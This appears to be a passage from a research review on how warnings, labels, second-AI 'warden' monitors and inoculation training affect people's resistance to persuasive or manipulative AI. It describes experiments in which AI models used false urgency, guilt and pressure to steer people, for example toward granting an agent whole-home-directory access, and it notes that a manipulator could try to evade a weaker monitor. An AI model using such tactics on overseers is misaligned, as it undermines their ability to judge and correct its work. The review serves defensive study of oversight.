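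Pooled across both experiments, the warnings reduced belief change by 48.1% (uncertainty range 36.8% to 59.5%). The reduction did not clearly vary between topics, or between facts and emotional appeals. In the second experiment, the extra line made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced belief change by 3.23 points on a 100-point scale, and the version with the extra line by 3.50. People could presumably work out within a message or two which side the model was on. An overseer usually knows this already, since an AI that explains its answer is nearly always arguing for it.

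The figure of one half depends on how the results are averaged. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the differences in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced belief change by 2.06 points, which is about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people in the control groups moved on average. This fraction is only a rough check, because the two averages weight the topics differently. It may also understate the effect, because some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, and here a milder answer counted as movement towards the AI's position.

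General trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted. The result eases the worry that warnings will put people off AI altogether, but people can trust AI in general and still resist everything a particular model tells them, including what is true. The experiments could not test whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones, because they used contested political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. They leave that question to future research.

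### When the AI is right

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings in a setting where resisting the AI was usually a mistake. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view under instructions not to make up evidence.

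A quarter of the participants saw no warning before the conversation. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The last group read the same text plus facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

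| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General notice of bias | About 1.17 | About 2%, could be due to chance |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the strongest warning. If the economists are right, that warning left about 12 more people in every hundred with a mistaken belief.

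Participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and pushed back harder, with no clear sign that they had simply dismissed the AI. This is the thoughtful resistance that Wood and Quinn describe, but here people used it to defend a mistake. The warnings slightly reduced trust in chatbots (by 0.10 standard deviations) and made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

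Republicans read that the model's training data leaned left, while Democrats read that the same model's data leaned right. The effect of the warning did not differ significantly between the two parties. People seem to have responded to the suggestion that the source was hostile without being able to judge whether it was true.

Such a warning could also lead people to reject correct answers. Suppose that an AI is right in 300 conversations and wrong in 100, that its arguments are equally persuasive in both, and that a warning always lowers the share of people who reverse their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Then about 37 fewer people would accept a correct answer and about 12 fewer would accept a wrong one. The warning would make people harder to persuade, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody appears to have tested the same warning both with an AI that argues for right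 answers and with one that argues for wrong ones, so it is unknown whether real warnings do better.

### Why one general warning did more than another

The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had almost no effect, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning reduced belief change by 45.9%. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the uncertainty range for the general notice, calculated from the reported figures, runs from a 12% increase in persuasion to a 17% reduction.

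The wording is the most obvious difference. The notice that failed called AI systems "helpful tools" and described bias as a flaw that developers were trying to correct, while the warning that worked told people that a model can have motives and can be instructed to manipulate them. This fits the older research, in which warnings had an effect when they revealed or implied that someone was about to argue against the participant's view. Attitudes barely moved in three early experiments that told people only the topic of a coming message.

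The subject matter may also have contributed. Opinions about the death penalty or traditional families depend heavily on values, so a sceptical listener can reject an argument without disputing any of its facts. The economic questions have answers that most experts accept. People who had read the mild notice may have looked at the arguments a little more carefully and found them sound.

That would be good news, because it would mean that general caution doesn't make sound arguments less persuasive. The partisan warnings are evidence against it. They weakened the same sound arguments on the same six topics, so people who became seriously suspicious resisted good arguments too. A direct test would use both general warnings on the same topic, with the AI arguing for the right answer in half of the conversations.

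### Labels that only name the source

Labeling a message as AI-generated is a weaker warning, because it identifies the author but doesn't suggest a motive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written messages about four fairly uncontroversial policies, including whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human as the author had no significant effect on this shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it.

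*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2024 study of 1,601 people. The AI label described the author as an expert model trained in US policy, which may have reassured readers as much as it warned them. Older people did respond more negatively to the AI label than to the human label.

Earlier studies had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source was less competent, but their opinion of the advice and their willingness to use it did not change.

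Labeling a message as AI-generated may even make people less wary of it. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which people were more open to opposing views when they believed the message came from an AI. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, stresses that the work doesn't address whether the information is accurate, so the same openness could make people more receptive to a false message.

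Overseers already know from their job that an AI wrote what they are reading, so labeling it as AI-written would be largely redundant.

### Warnings that come too late

An organisation may discover that a model is unreliable only after people have read its output. Wood and Quinn left out experiments in which the warning followed the message, but memory researchers have studied this order. In a typical experiment, people watch an event, read an account of it that contains false details, and then take a memory test. Blank and Launay's 2014 meta-analysis of 25 such studies found that warning people after they had read the misleading account reduced the account's effect on memory by more than half on average. But remembering an event is a different task from judging an argument, and the participants had seen the event themselves. A reviewer who relied on an AI's summary may have no independent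 memory to check it against.

Telling people what was wrong seems to help more than only warning them. In Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis of attempts to correct misinformation, rebuttals given after a false claim had an average correlation of 0.38 with reduced belief, compared with 0.16 for forewarnings. The immediate corrections in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues combined a warning with a rebuttal of particular claims, and they more than reversed the AI's effect.

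A rebuttal is more likely than a general warning to help readers tell true claims from false ones, because it targets a specific claim. But someone has to know that the claim is false before they can write the rebuttal. A general warning is easy to give because it doesn't require that knowledge, but it also can't identify which claims are false.

### Evaluators who know that the AI makes mistakes

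Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to an overseer's work. They paid 106 British freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75% were correct. For each question, participants said how likely each of two options was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online without AI for about 20 minutes (roughly 16 hours per person across all the questions) and gave a final estimate.

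After this research, participants chose the right option 74% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking. On average, the research increased their confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Participants' written comments suggest why. When they found nothing that contradicted the AI, many took this as evidence that it was right, although they often lacked the knowledge to recognise a contradiction. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, reasoned that the AI was right more often than not and accepted its answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. In this case, participants believed, correctly, that the model was usually right.

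Participants' confidence moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had picked up some signs of error. These signs were rarely strong enough to make them reject an answer.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking. The lists did not improve accuracy. People with a list moved towards wrong answers as much as people without one, but moved less towards right answers. Experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

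Everyone in this experiment read the same caution, so the results can't show whether people would have done worse without it. They do show how little a mild caution achieves when evaluators have no view of their own to defend. Before seeing GPT-4's answer, participants on average gave the right option only a slightly better than 50% chance, whereas the warned students in the older experiments already had opinions to rely on.

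A stronger warning would probably have made the freelancers reject more answers. That alone would not have raised their scores, because 36 of the 48 answers were right and they could not reliably pick out the 12 wrong ones. They saw the same caution for every answer, so it gave them no reason to doubt the wrong ones more than the right ones. The instruction to be conservative had the same drawback with Cai and colleagues' AI judges.

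## Warnings from a second AI during the conversation

A second AI that reads the conversation as it happens could be more selective than a fixed warning, because it can stay silent until something looks suspicious and then explain the problem. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such an adviser, which they call a "warden", on people making decisions. They also measured how often the warden discouraged people from making good decisions, which trials of warnings rarely do.

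### How the adviser works

The adviser is an ordinary language model with a page of instructions. After each message from the first AI, it reads the conversation so far and either sends the user a private note or sends nothing. It can't block or rewrite messages, and the first AI never sees the notes. Its instructions are to warn the user when it sees tactics such as false urgency, guilt or growing pressure after a refusal, and to stay silent when a request looks routine or its concerns are speculative. Each note gives a risk level and a two- or three-sentence warning that includes one concrete action.

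The researchers recruited 120 members of the public online, and each person discussed four decisions with an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants had a second AI as an adviser in all four conversations, and the rest had no adviser. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the manipulative AI, and the adviser was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, weaker model.

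| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Fall in its success rate with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points (could be due to chance) |
| Giving a coding agent access to files for a website | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Pitching a bold or a safe strategy to a board | The bold strategy, though the data suggested it might pay less | 38 points |
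| Investing in one of three funds | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |

Across the four decisions, people made the bad choice the manipulative AI was pushing 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% of the time with it. The first figure includes anyone who would have made that choice without being pushed. Each decision had only about 30 manipulative conversations with the adviser and 30 without, so the differences between decisions are uncertain.

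The file-access decision is closest to an overseer's work. When the manipulative agent asked for access to the home directory, the adviser pointed out in one note that this would expose all the user's personal files and that a website project didn't need them. That is useful to know whatever the agent's motives are. In the board pitch, by contrast, the adviser identified the agent's tactics as guilt and peer pressure.

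### Why the adviser raised false alarms

When the first AI was honest, the adviser lowered the share of good decisions by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Wachowiak and colleagues give no uncertainty range for this figure. A rough calculation from the number of conversations suggests the true drop could be anywhere from about zero to 18 points.

The transcripts show that honest disagreement can look a lot like manipulation. In the hiring decision, the adviser too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In one note, it warned that the AI had raised new doubts about a candidate just after the user said they preferred that person. A good consultant would raise doubts too if the user was about to hire the weaker candidate.

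In the investment decision, some people already wanted to avoid the worst outcome, although their task was to maximise returns. The adviser encouraged this caution and treated the honest AI's arguments about average returns as possible manipulation.

The harm from the adviser was less clear in the other two decisions. People with the adviser were less willing to give an honest coding agent the folder access it needed, but they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading a particular file. This counted as a worse outcome in the experiment, though many security engineers would prefer it. In the board pitch, people who talked to the honest AI made better choices when they also had the adviser.

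The adviser probably improved people's judgment as well as making them more suspicious. If between 70% and 95% of people made the right decision with the honest AI alone, the reported changes would mean an increase of about 0.4 to 0.7 in d′, a measure of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. General warnings have not been shown to improve this ability.

But the first AI was always either honest and right or manipulative and wrong. Overseers also have to deal with honest mistakes, as when a coding agent calmly reports a fix that doesn't work. An adviser that looks for pressure and guilt would not flag such a mistake, and an overseer might take its silence as a sign that the work is sound.

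### Simulations with AI in the user's place

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model made the decision instead of a person. The 14 scenarios included a hospital administrator under pressure to override a triage system and a safety reviewer asked to release a model with unresolved problems. The adviser cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but the rate of good decisions with an honest AI also fell by 14.8 percentage points.

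After statistical adjustment for differences between scenarios and models, the adviser lowered the manipulative AI's success rate from 32.2% to 7.4% and the honest AI's from 93.0% to 82.3%. On signal detection measures calculated from these rates, the AI targets became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from 1.94 to 2.37) and much stricter about accepting any advice (the criterion rose from −0.51 to 0.26).

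These models followed the adviser's warnings about a manipulative AI much more closely than people did, so the simulations are better for comparing advisers than for predicting how much an adviser would help a person. Weak advisers did nearly as well as strong ones: the manipulative AI succeeded 13.5% of the time when the adviser was no more capable than the target, and 10.8% when the adviser was as capable as the manipulator. This is encouraging because an organisation may trust only its weaker models to monitor a stronger one.

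*Under the Influence* (2026) also suggests that general ability is a poor guide to choosing an adviser. In its experiments, AI agents gave one another advice on a puzzle game, and the models that were good at the puzzle were not necessarily good at spotting bad advice. An organisation would do better to test an adviser's warnings directly. However, Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test a manipulator that was trying to get past the adviser, and a strong model that tried might fool a weak adviser.

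The manipulative AI's success rate was 23 points lower when the adviser could explain its concern in its notes than when it could only send a fixed risk warning. Simply telling the target to be sceptical worked fairly well, but several advisers did better. Whether people also need the explanations is unknown.

### How common manipulation must be for the adviser to help

The adviser prevents bad decisions in manipulative conversations and causes them in honest ones, so its value depends on how common manipulation is. Let p be the share of conversations that are manipulative, and suppose that every bad decision costs the same. In the human experiment, the adviser prevented 35.0 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and caused 8.6 per 100 honest ones. It therefore helps overall when

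35.0p > 8.6(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. If only 5% of conversations are manipulative, then out of 1,000 conversations the adviser prevents about 18 bad decisions and causes about 82.

If giving in to manipulation does k times as much harm as heeding a false alarm, the adviser helps when p is above 8.6/(35.0k + 8.6), so the threshold falls quickly as k rises. The table also shows the thresholds for the simulations, using their figures of 22.3 and 14.8 points.

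| Cost of giving in to manipulation, compared with a false alarm | Threshold with human participants | Threshold with AI targets |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times as high | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 times as high | 0.25% | 0.66% |

These thresholds are rough, especially because the loss from false alarms is so uncertain. If that loss were 18 points, the threshold for people with equal losses would be about 34% instead of 20%.

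Real rates of manipulation vary widely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Such potential is not the same as manipulation, but if manipulation were that rare, giving in to it would have to be about 245 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the adviser. By contrast, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined companion apps' replies to users saying goodbye. In five of the six apps, between 13.5% and 59.0% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with an average of 37.4%. The sixth app produced none.

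An organisation could therefore use the adviser only for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as giving an agent access to private files. It could also show people only the high-risk notes. In the simulations, the adviser sent more than twice as many high-risk notes when the AI was manipulative as when it was honest, while medium-risk notes were more common when the AI was honest. Nobody has tested whether hiding the medium-risk notes would keep most of the protection.

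### Alerts, labels and forced replies

A second human experiment also found that live alerts can change decisions. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at ten set points. A separate model checked each message, and a cartoon dog barked when it detected a tactic. People followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without alerts, 53.7% with alerts they could dismiss, and 63.0% when they had to write a reply to each alert before continuing. The last figure was not clearly different from either of the others.

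One decision had a fairly clear right answer, because the chatbot promoted a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people without alerts chose the promoted hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the alerts. Other decisions are harder to interpret. Rejecting a suggestion because it came with a compliment is not necessarily good judgment, since the suggestion may have been fine.

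The alerts were also often wrong. People who received them saw about four false alerts in 28 messages, 18 of which were meant to be free of manipulation. At that rate, an honest conversation of ten messages would produce about two false alerts. But the chatbot was manipulative in every condition, so the experiment can't show how many good decisions the alerts would turn into bad ones when an AI was honest.

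*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found a much larger reduction in persuasion, but the labels came from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic it was about to use. Real overseers won't have that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, their AI classifier agreed with human annotators barely more than expected by chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

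The adviser in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues had no access to the manipulator's plan either, but it still helped. Its task was probably easier, because it didn't have to sort each message into one of 17 tactics. It could also judge the request itself. For example, it warned that a website project didn't need the user's home directory.

### How the adviser compares with restatement

The adviser adds information and leaves the original message in view, while a restatement replaces the message. In the website-change example, tone-stripping removed the agent's appeal to what "serious" teams would do. An adviser could instead point out the pressure and tell the engineer to ask what the failing tests cover. The pressure then becomes a reason to check the work, and the engineer can reread the message to judge whether the warning is fair.

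A warned engineer still reads the rhetoric, and the warning may not cancel its effect. People with the adviser still did what the manipulative AI was pushing for 30.4% of the time. Unlike a rewriter that treats every message the same way, the adviser also has to judge whether each message is manipulative, and its mistakes cause false alarms.

No trial has compared the two defences directly. An organisation could combine them by showing the restatement first, with the adviser's note and a link to the original, but the overseer would then have three texts to read instead of one.

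### An adviser that is wrong or persuasive

People can also trust the second AI too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined this with raters hired online to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. A second AI searched the web for evidence and reached its own verdict. The study focused on 280 difficult sentences, on which the second AI was right only about 60% of the time, and varied which parts of the AI's work the raters saw.

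When raters saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy on the sentences the assistant had judged correctly rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, raters were significantly less accurate than they were without help.

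In a later round with more practised raters, evidence alone no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were without help. An adviser that helps new reviewers could therefore make them less accurate as they gain experience.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar limit when people saw an AI's two most likely answers to difficult questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right but did not clearly improve when it was wrong. Both results suggest that an adviser should show the overseer the failing tests or the missing document instead of recommending approval or rejection.

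A constant second opinion can also make people distrust an AI that is right. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people used an AI's help to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's answer, people accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy didn't clearly change. The results were similar whether people were told the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

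In a third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Advice on request might suit a careful auditor, but someone whom a message has already misled may see no reason to ask.

A more serious danger is an adviser that steers people on purpose. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their monitor as a second layer of persuasion and argue that it needs independent auditing. Their dismissible alerts changed people's decisions, but people didn't report being more aware of manipulation, so a company could use similar alerts to push its own products. The first AI might also influence the adviser, since the adviser reads everything it writes.

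Choosing an adviser and a main AI from different developers may reduce the chance that both make the same mistakes. An organisation can also test the adviser by mixing answers it knows to be right or wrong into the work its reviewers judge, then measuring how often the adviser's notes change the reviewers' verdicts on each kind.

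## Inoculation: training people to recognise manipulation

Inoculation trains people beforehand so that they can resist manipulation later without an adviser reading every conversation as it happens. Researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people, mostly with news headlines, but still disagree about what participants learn.

### McGuire's theory

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A vaccine contains a weakened virus, which prompts the body to make antibodies before it meets the real one. McGuire argued that a weak attack on a belief could similarly prepare people to resist a strong one.

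In a typical experiment, people rate how sure they are of a widely accepted claim. One group then reads or writes answers to weak arguments against it. Later, everyone reads a strong argument against the claim and again rates how sure they are of it. McGuire found that inoculated people held on to their belief better than people who had read only arguments in its favour, or nothing.

Inoculation theory has two parts, threat and refutation in advance. Threat is the realisation that a belief is open to attack, which gives people a reason to prepare. Refutation in advance gives them the answers they will need. Forewarning provides only the threat, so people have to find their own counterarguments.

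A trainer could create a sense of threat for the engineer reviewing the website change by describing how an agent once got a harmful change past a colleague. For the refutation, the trainer would explain why a 98% pass rate doesn't show that a change is safe unless the reviewer knows which tests failed.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) summarises a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which confirmed that inoculation works in many settings and protects people better than supporting arguments alone. The meta-analysis also found "umbrella protection", meaning that people resisted arguments the training had not covered. That would be valuable for overseers, since no trainer can foresee every argument an AI will make.

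But these experiments tested whether people could defend a belief they already held, and that belief was usually true. As with forewarning, someone could use the same training to defend a mistaken belief.

### Training against claims and against techniques

A trainer can inoculate people against a particular claim or against a technique that could support any claim. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) calls these issue-based and technique-based inoculation. Issue-based training could teach an engineer to doubt an agent's claim that all tests passed unless a test log comes with it, because agents are known to make that claim falsely. Technique-based training would teach the engineer to notice false urgency in any message.

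Claim-based training is more precise, but it is limited to errors that recur, because someone has to know the false claim in advance. Technique-based training covers more, but honest messages use many of the same techniques, such as urgency when there is a real deadline.

In the simplest form of training, people read a text or write their own refutations. Other forms use video. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about common manipulation techniques. Komissarov reports a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos of this kind as advertisements, at about five cents a view.

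The best-known format is *Bad News*, a browser game that more than a million people have played. Players try to gain followers and credibility by spreading misinformation. Along the way they learn six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. A game takes about 15 minutes.

More elaborate formats don't necessarily work better. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 people. Claim-based training raised belief in true information more than technique-based training did. Passive formats, such as graphics and courses, also raised it more than active formats, which in this analysis meant videos and games.

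### What players of *Bad News* learn

In early studies of the game *Bad News*, people rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, used 18 fake headlines and concluded that the game made people better at spotting misinformation techniques. But a player who had come to distrust all news would also rate fake headlines as less reliable.

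*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to distinguish between these two explanations. The reanalysis used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which is related to the d′ calculation but doesn't assume the two bell curves have the same spread.

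Someone who rates headlines from 1 to 7 could put the cutoff between "true" and "false" anywhere on the scale. A ROC curve shows the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines rated above each possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who rates every true headline above every false one. It stays the same if a person lowers every rating by one point, as long as no rating would fall below 1.

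When the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games did not make people better at telling them apart. They made people more likely to call any headline false. The most informative experiments are the three that had both *Bad News* players and a control group. The table gives the change between the two tests in standard deviations, taken from *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). A positive number in the last two columns means people became more inclined to answer "false".

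| People in the experiment | Discrimination, players | Discrimination, control group | Suspicion of all headlines, players | Suspicion of all headlines, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 118 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 1.40 | 0.55 |
| 110 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

None of the changes in discrimination was statistically significant, but all three groups of players became significantly more suspicious. The control group in the second experiment did too, which suggests that rating headlines twice can make people warier even without training. Many other *Bad News* experiments had no control group, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of the game.

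Two studies did find that players were better at telling true headlines from false ones after the game. The first had more than 14,000 players, but its researchers had invented the false headlines, and the true ones had been widely covered in the news. Players rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale before playing. If people already know that a headline is true, becoming more suspicious will change their ratings only of the headlines they are unsure about, which can look like better judgment.

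The other study, with 1,002 people in India, found a larger gain (0.45 standard deviations). Everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same different set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

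This result weakens the case for *Bad News*, but it doesn't explain the earlier gain. If easier headlines had caused that gain, the 74 participants who saw them in the original order should have improved too, but they did not. The new experiment also found no overall rise in suspicion, although the critics had found one in most earlier data. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a change of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could have missed a much smaller benefit.

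Each test in both Indian studies contained six fake headlines and two true ones, so a person who called everything false would get six of the eight right. With so few true headlines, one unusual item can also strongly affect the result.

### Two larger analyses that disagree

Researchers who support inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

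*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (2025), a preprint, reached the opposite conclusion. It combines 30 experiments with 30,530 people in a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, including some that no experiment has tested against each other. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older relatives all made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but no better at telling true from false.

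| Analysis | Data | Training | Discrimination | Suspicion of all news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five studies | Two games | No improvement | Rose |
| Lu and colleagues | 42 studies, 42,530 people | Texts, courses, graphics, videos and games | Improved | Fell, if anything: belief in true information rose |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments, 37,025 people | Games and videos | Improved | No clear change |
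| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* | 30 experiments, 30,530 people | Many kinds; inoculation was a small part | No improvement | Rose |

The preprint is weaker evidence against inoculation than its size suggests. Its supporting information shows that only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation. Of the 30,530 people in the extended analysis, 2,711 received inoculation alone and 1,466 received it combined with feedback, compared with 7,894 who received media literacy training.

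The preprint's researchers also had to turn rating scales into "true" and "false" answers. When a scale had an odd number of points, they treated the middle rating as missing and excluded participants with missing values. They lost 28% of participants overall. People who choose the middle rating are unsure, and much of the training's purpose is to help them. The Indian studies of *Bad News* used a seven-point scale, so the rule about middle ratings would have affected data like theirs.

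Lu and colleagues measured how well people discriminate between true and false items by subtracting their ratings of false items from their ratings of true ones. Higham and colleagues have shown that this gap can change just because people use the rating scale differently. Still, belief in true information rose by 0.20 standard deviations, which is hard to explain if inoculation only spreads distrust. Claim-based training may account for part of the rise, because a text that refutes a false claim about the climate often also states the correct fact. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that in the studies covered by both meta-analyses, Lu and colleagues also found mostly negative effects on the credibility of true news.

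### Why the analyses conflict

Format can't be the whole explanation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not include videos, but Simchon and colleagues, who did, found a benefit from games too.

The small size of the effect may matter more. In all three controlled experiments in the first table, discrimination improved slightly more among players than in the control group. None of these differences could be distinguished from chance, but pooling dozens of experiments can reveal a small effect that each one missed. If that happened here, the two sides disagree less about the data than about whether such a small benefit is worth having. However, an experiment with 2,558 participants counts against this explanation. Those who only played *Bad News* did not improve in discrimination and became more suspicious by 0.35 standard deviations.

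The choice of test items could also produce the conflict. If training teaches people to distrust emotional language, they will do well on a test where researchers have written false headlines full of it and true ones without it. Real headlines are harder to judge, because reputable newspapers also run emotional and polarising stories. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden tested the game against real misinformation that had gone viral and concluded that it helped. In the ROC reanalysis of their first experiment, with 1,216 players, however, discrimination rose by only 0.02 standard deviations, while suspicion rose by 0.37.

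The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, raises the related concern that Simchon and colleagues analysed only experiments from their own research group. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them would not correct it. Stafford nevertheless praises the open data and preregistration, and became more inclined to think that inoculation works.

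Some of the critics' evidence also comes from their own group, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham co-authored the Indian experiment with Seabrooke. To settle the matter, an independent team would need to run a test with a large set of real headlines, equal numbers of true and false ones, and a control group.

Current evidence suggests that inoculation makes people slightly better at spotting the tricks they have studied, and that some versions also make them distrust honest news. The size of each effect probably depends on what the training contains. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an exploratory analysis in which inoculation gave some protection without causing general distrust. People whose inoculation focused on accuracy became slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard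 deviations). Their judgments of true statements barely changed, but neither did their judgments of false statements that supported climate action, so the protection was narrow as well as small.

### Training people to recognise good information

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* may fail to improve people's ability to tell true news from false because it concentrates on falsehood. That ability also depends on recognising true news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Making people more suspicious would worsen their recognition of true news, which is already the weaker of the two skills.

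Feedback on practice examples might help. In the experiment with 2,558 people, some participants did exercises with feedback after playing *Bad News*. Their discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations and their suspicion by 0.16, less than half the rise in suspicion among people who only played the game. The gain in discrimination is tiny, but the smaller rise in suspicion is useful.

Seabrooke and colleagues also recommend inductive learning, in which people see many labelled examples and pick up the differences without learning explicit rules. They report that it made people markedly better at telling real faces from AI-generated ones. It might suit reviewers too, since experienced engineers often sense that something is wrong with a change before they can say why. Nobody appears to have tried it with AI arguments.

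Paying people for accuracy may do more than training. In the network meta-analysis, financial incentives improved discrimination without making people stricter. But incentives didn't fully protect the raters in Wen and colleagues' study, who were paid more for correct verdicts and still accepted many wrong answers. Rewards can make people try harder to use the evidence they have, but don't supply missing evidence.

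### Playing the part of a language model

Most inoculation research deals with misinformation written by people. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute exercise meant to protect people against persuasive AI. Participants act as a language model in training: they predict the next word in a sentence, imitate example answers to questions, and choose between two responses to earn a reward, as a chatbot does in RLHF. They also see examples of manipulation and produce persuasive messages about losing weight. Unlike classic inoculation, the exercise mainly teaches people about the source of a message rather than how to refute particular arguments.

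The researchers recruited American adults online and analysed data from 274 of them. About half did the exercise, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money without giving a proper reason, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". The money was hypothetical, but participants were asked to act as if it were real.

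The exercise lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The uncertainty range runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the evidence is only just strong enough to rule out chance.

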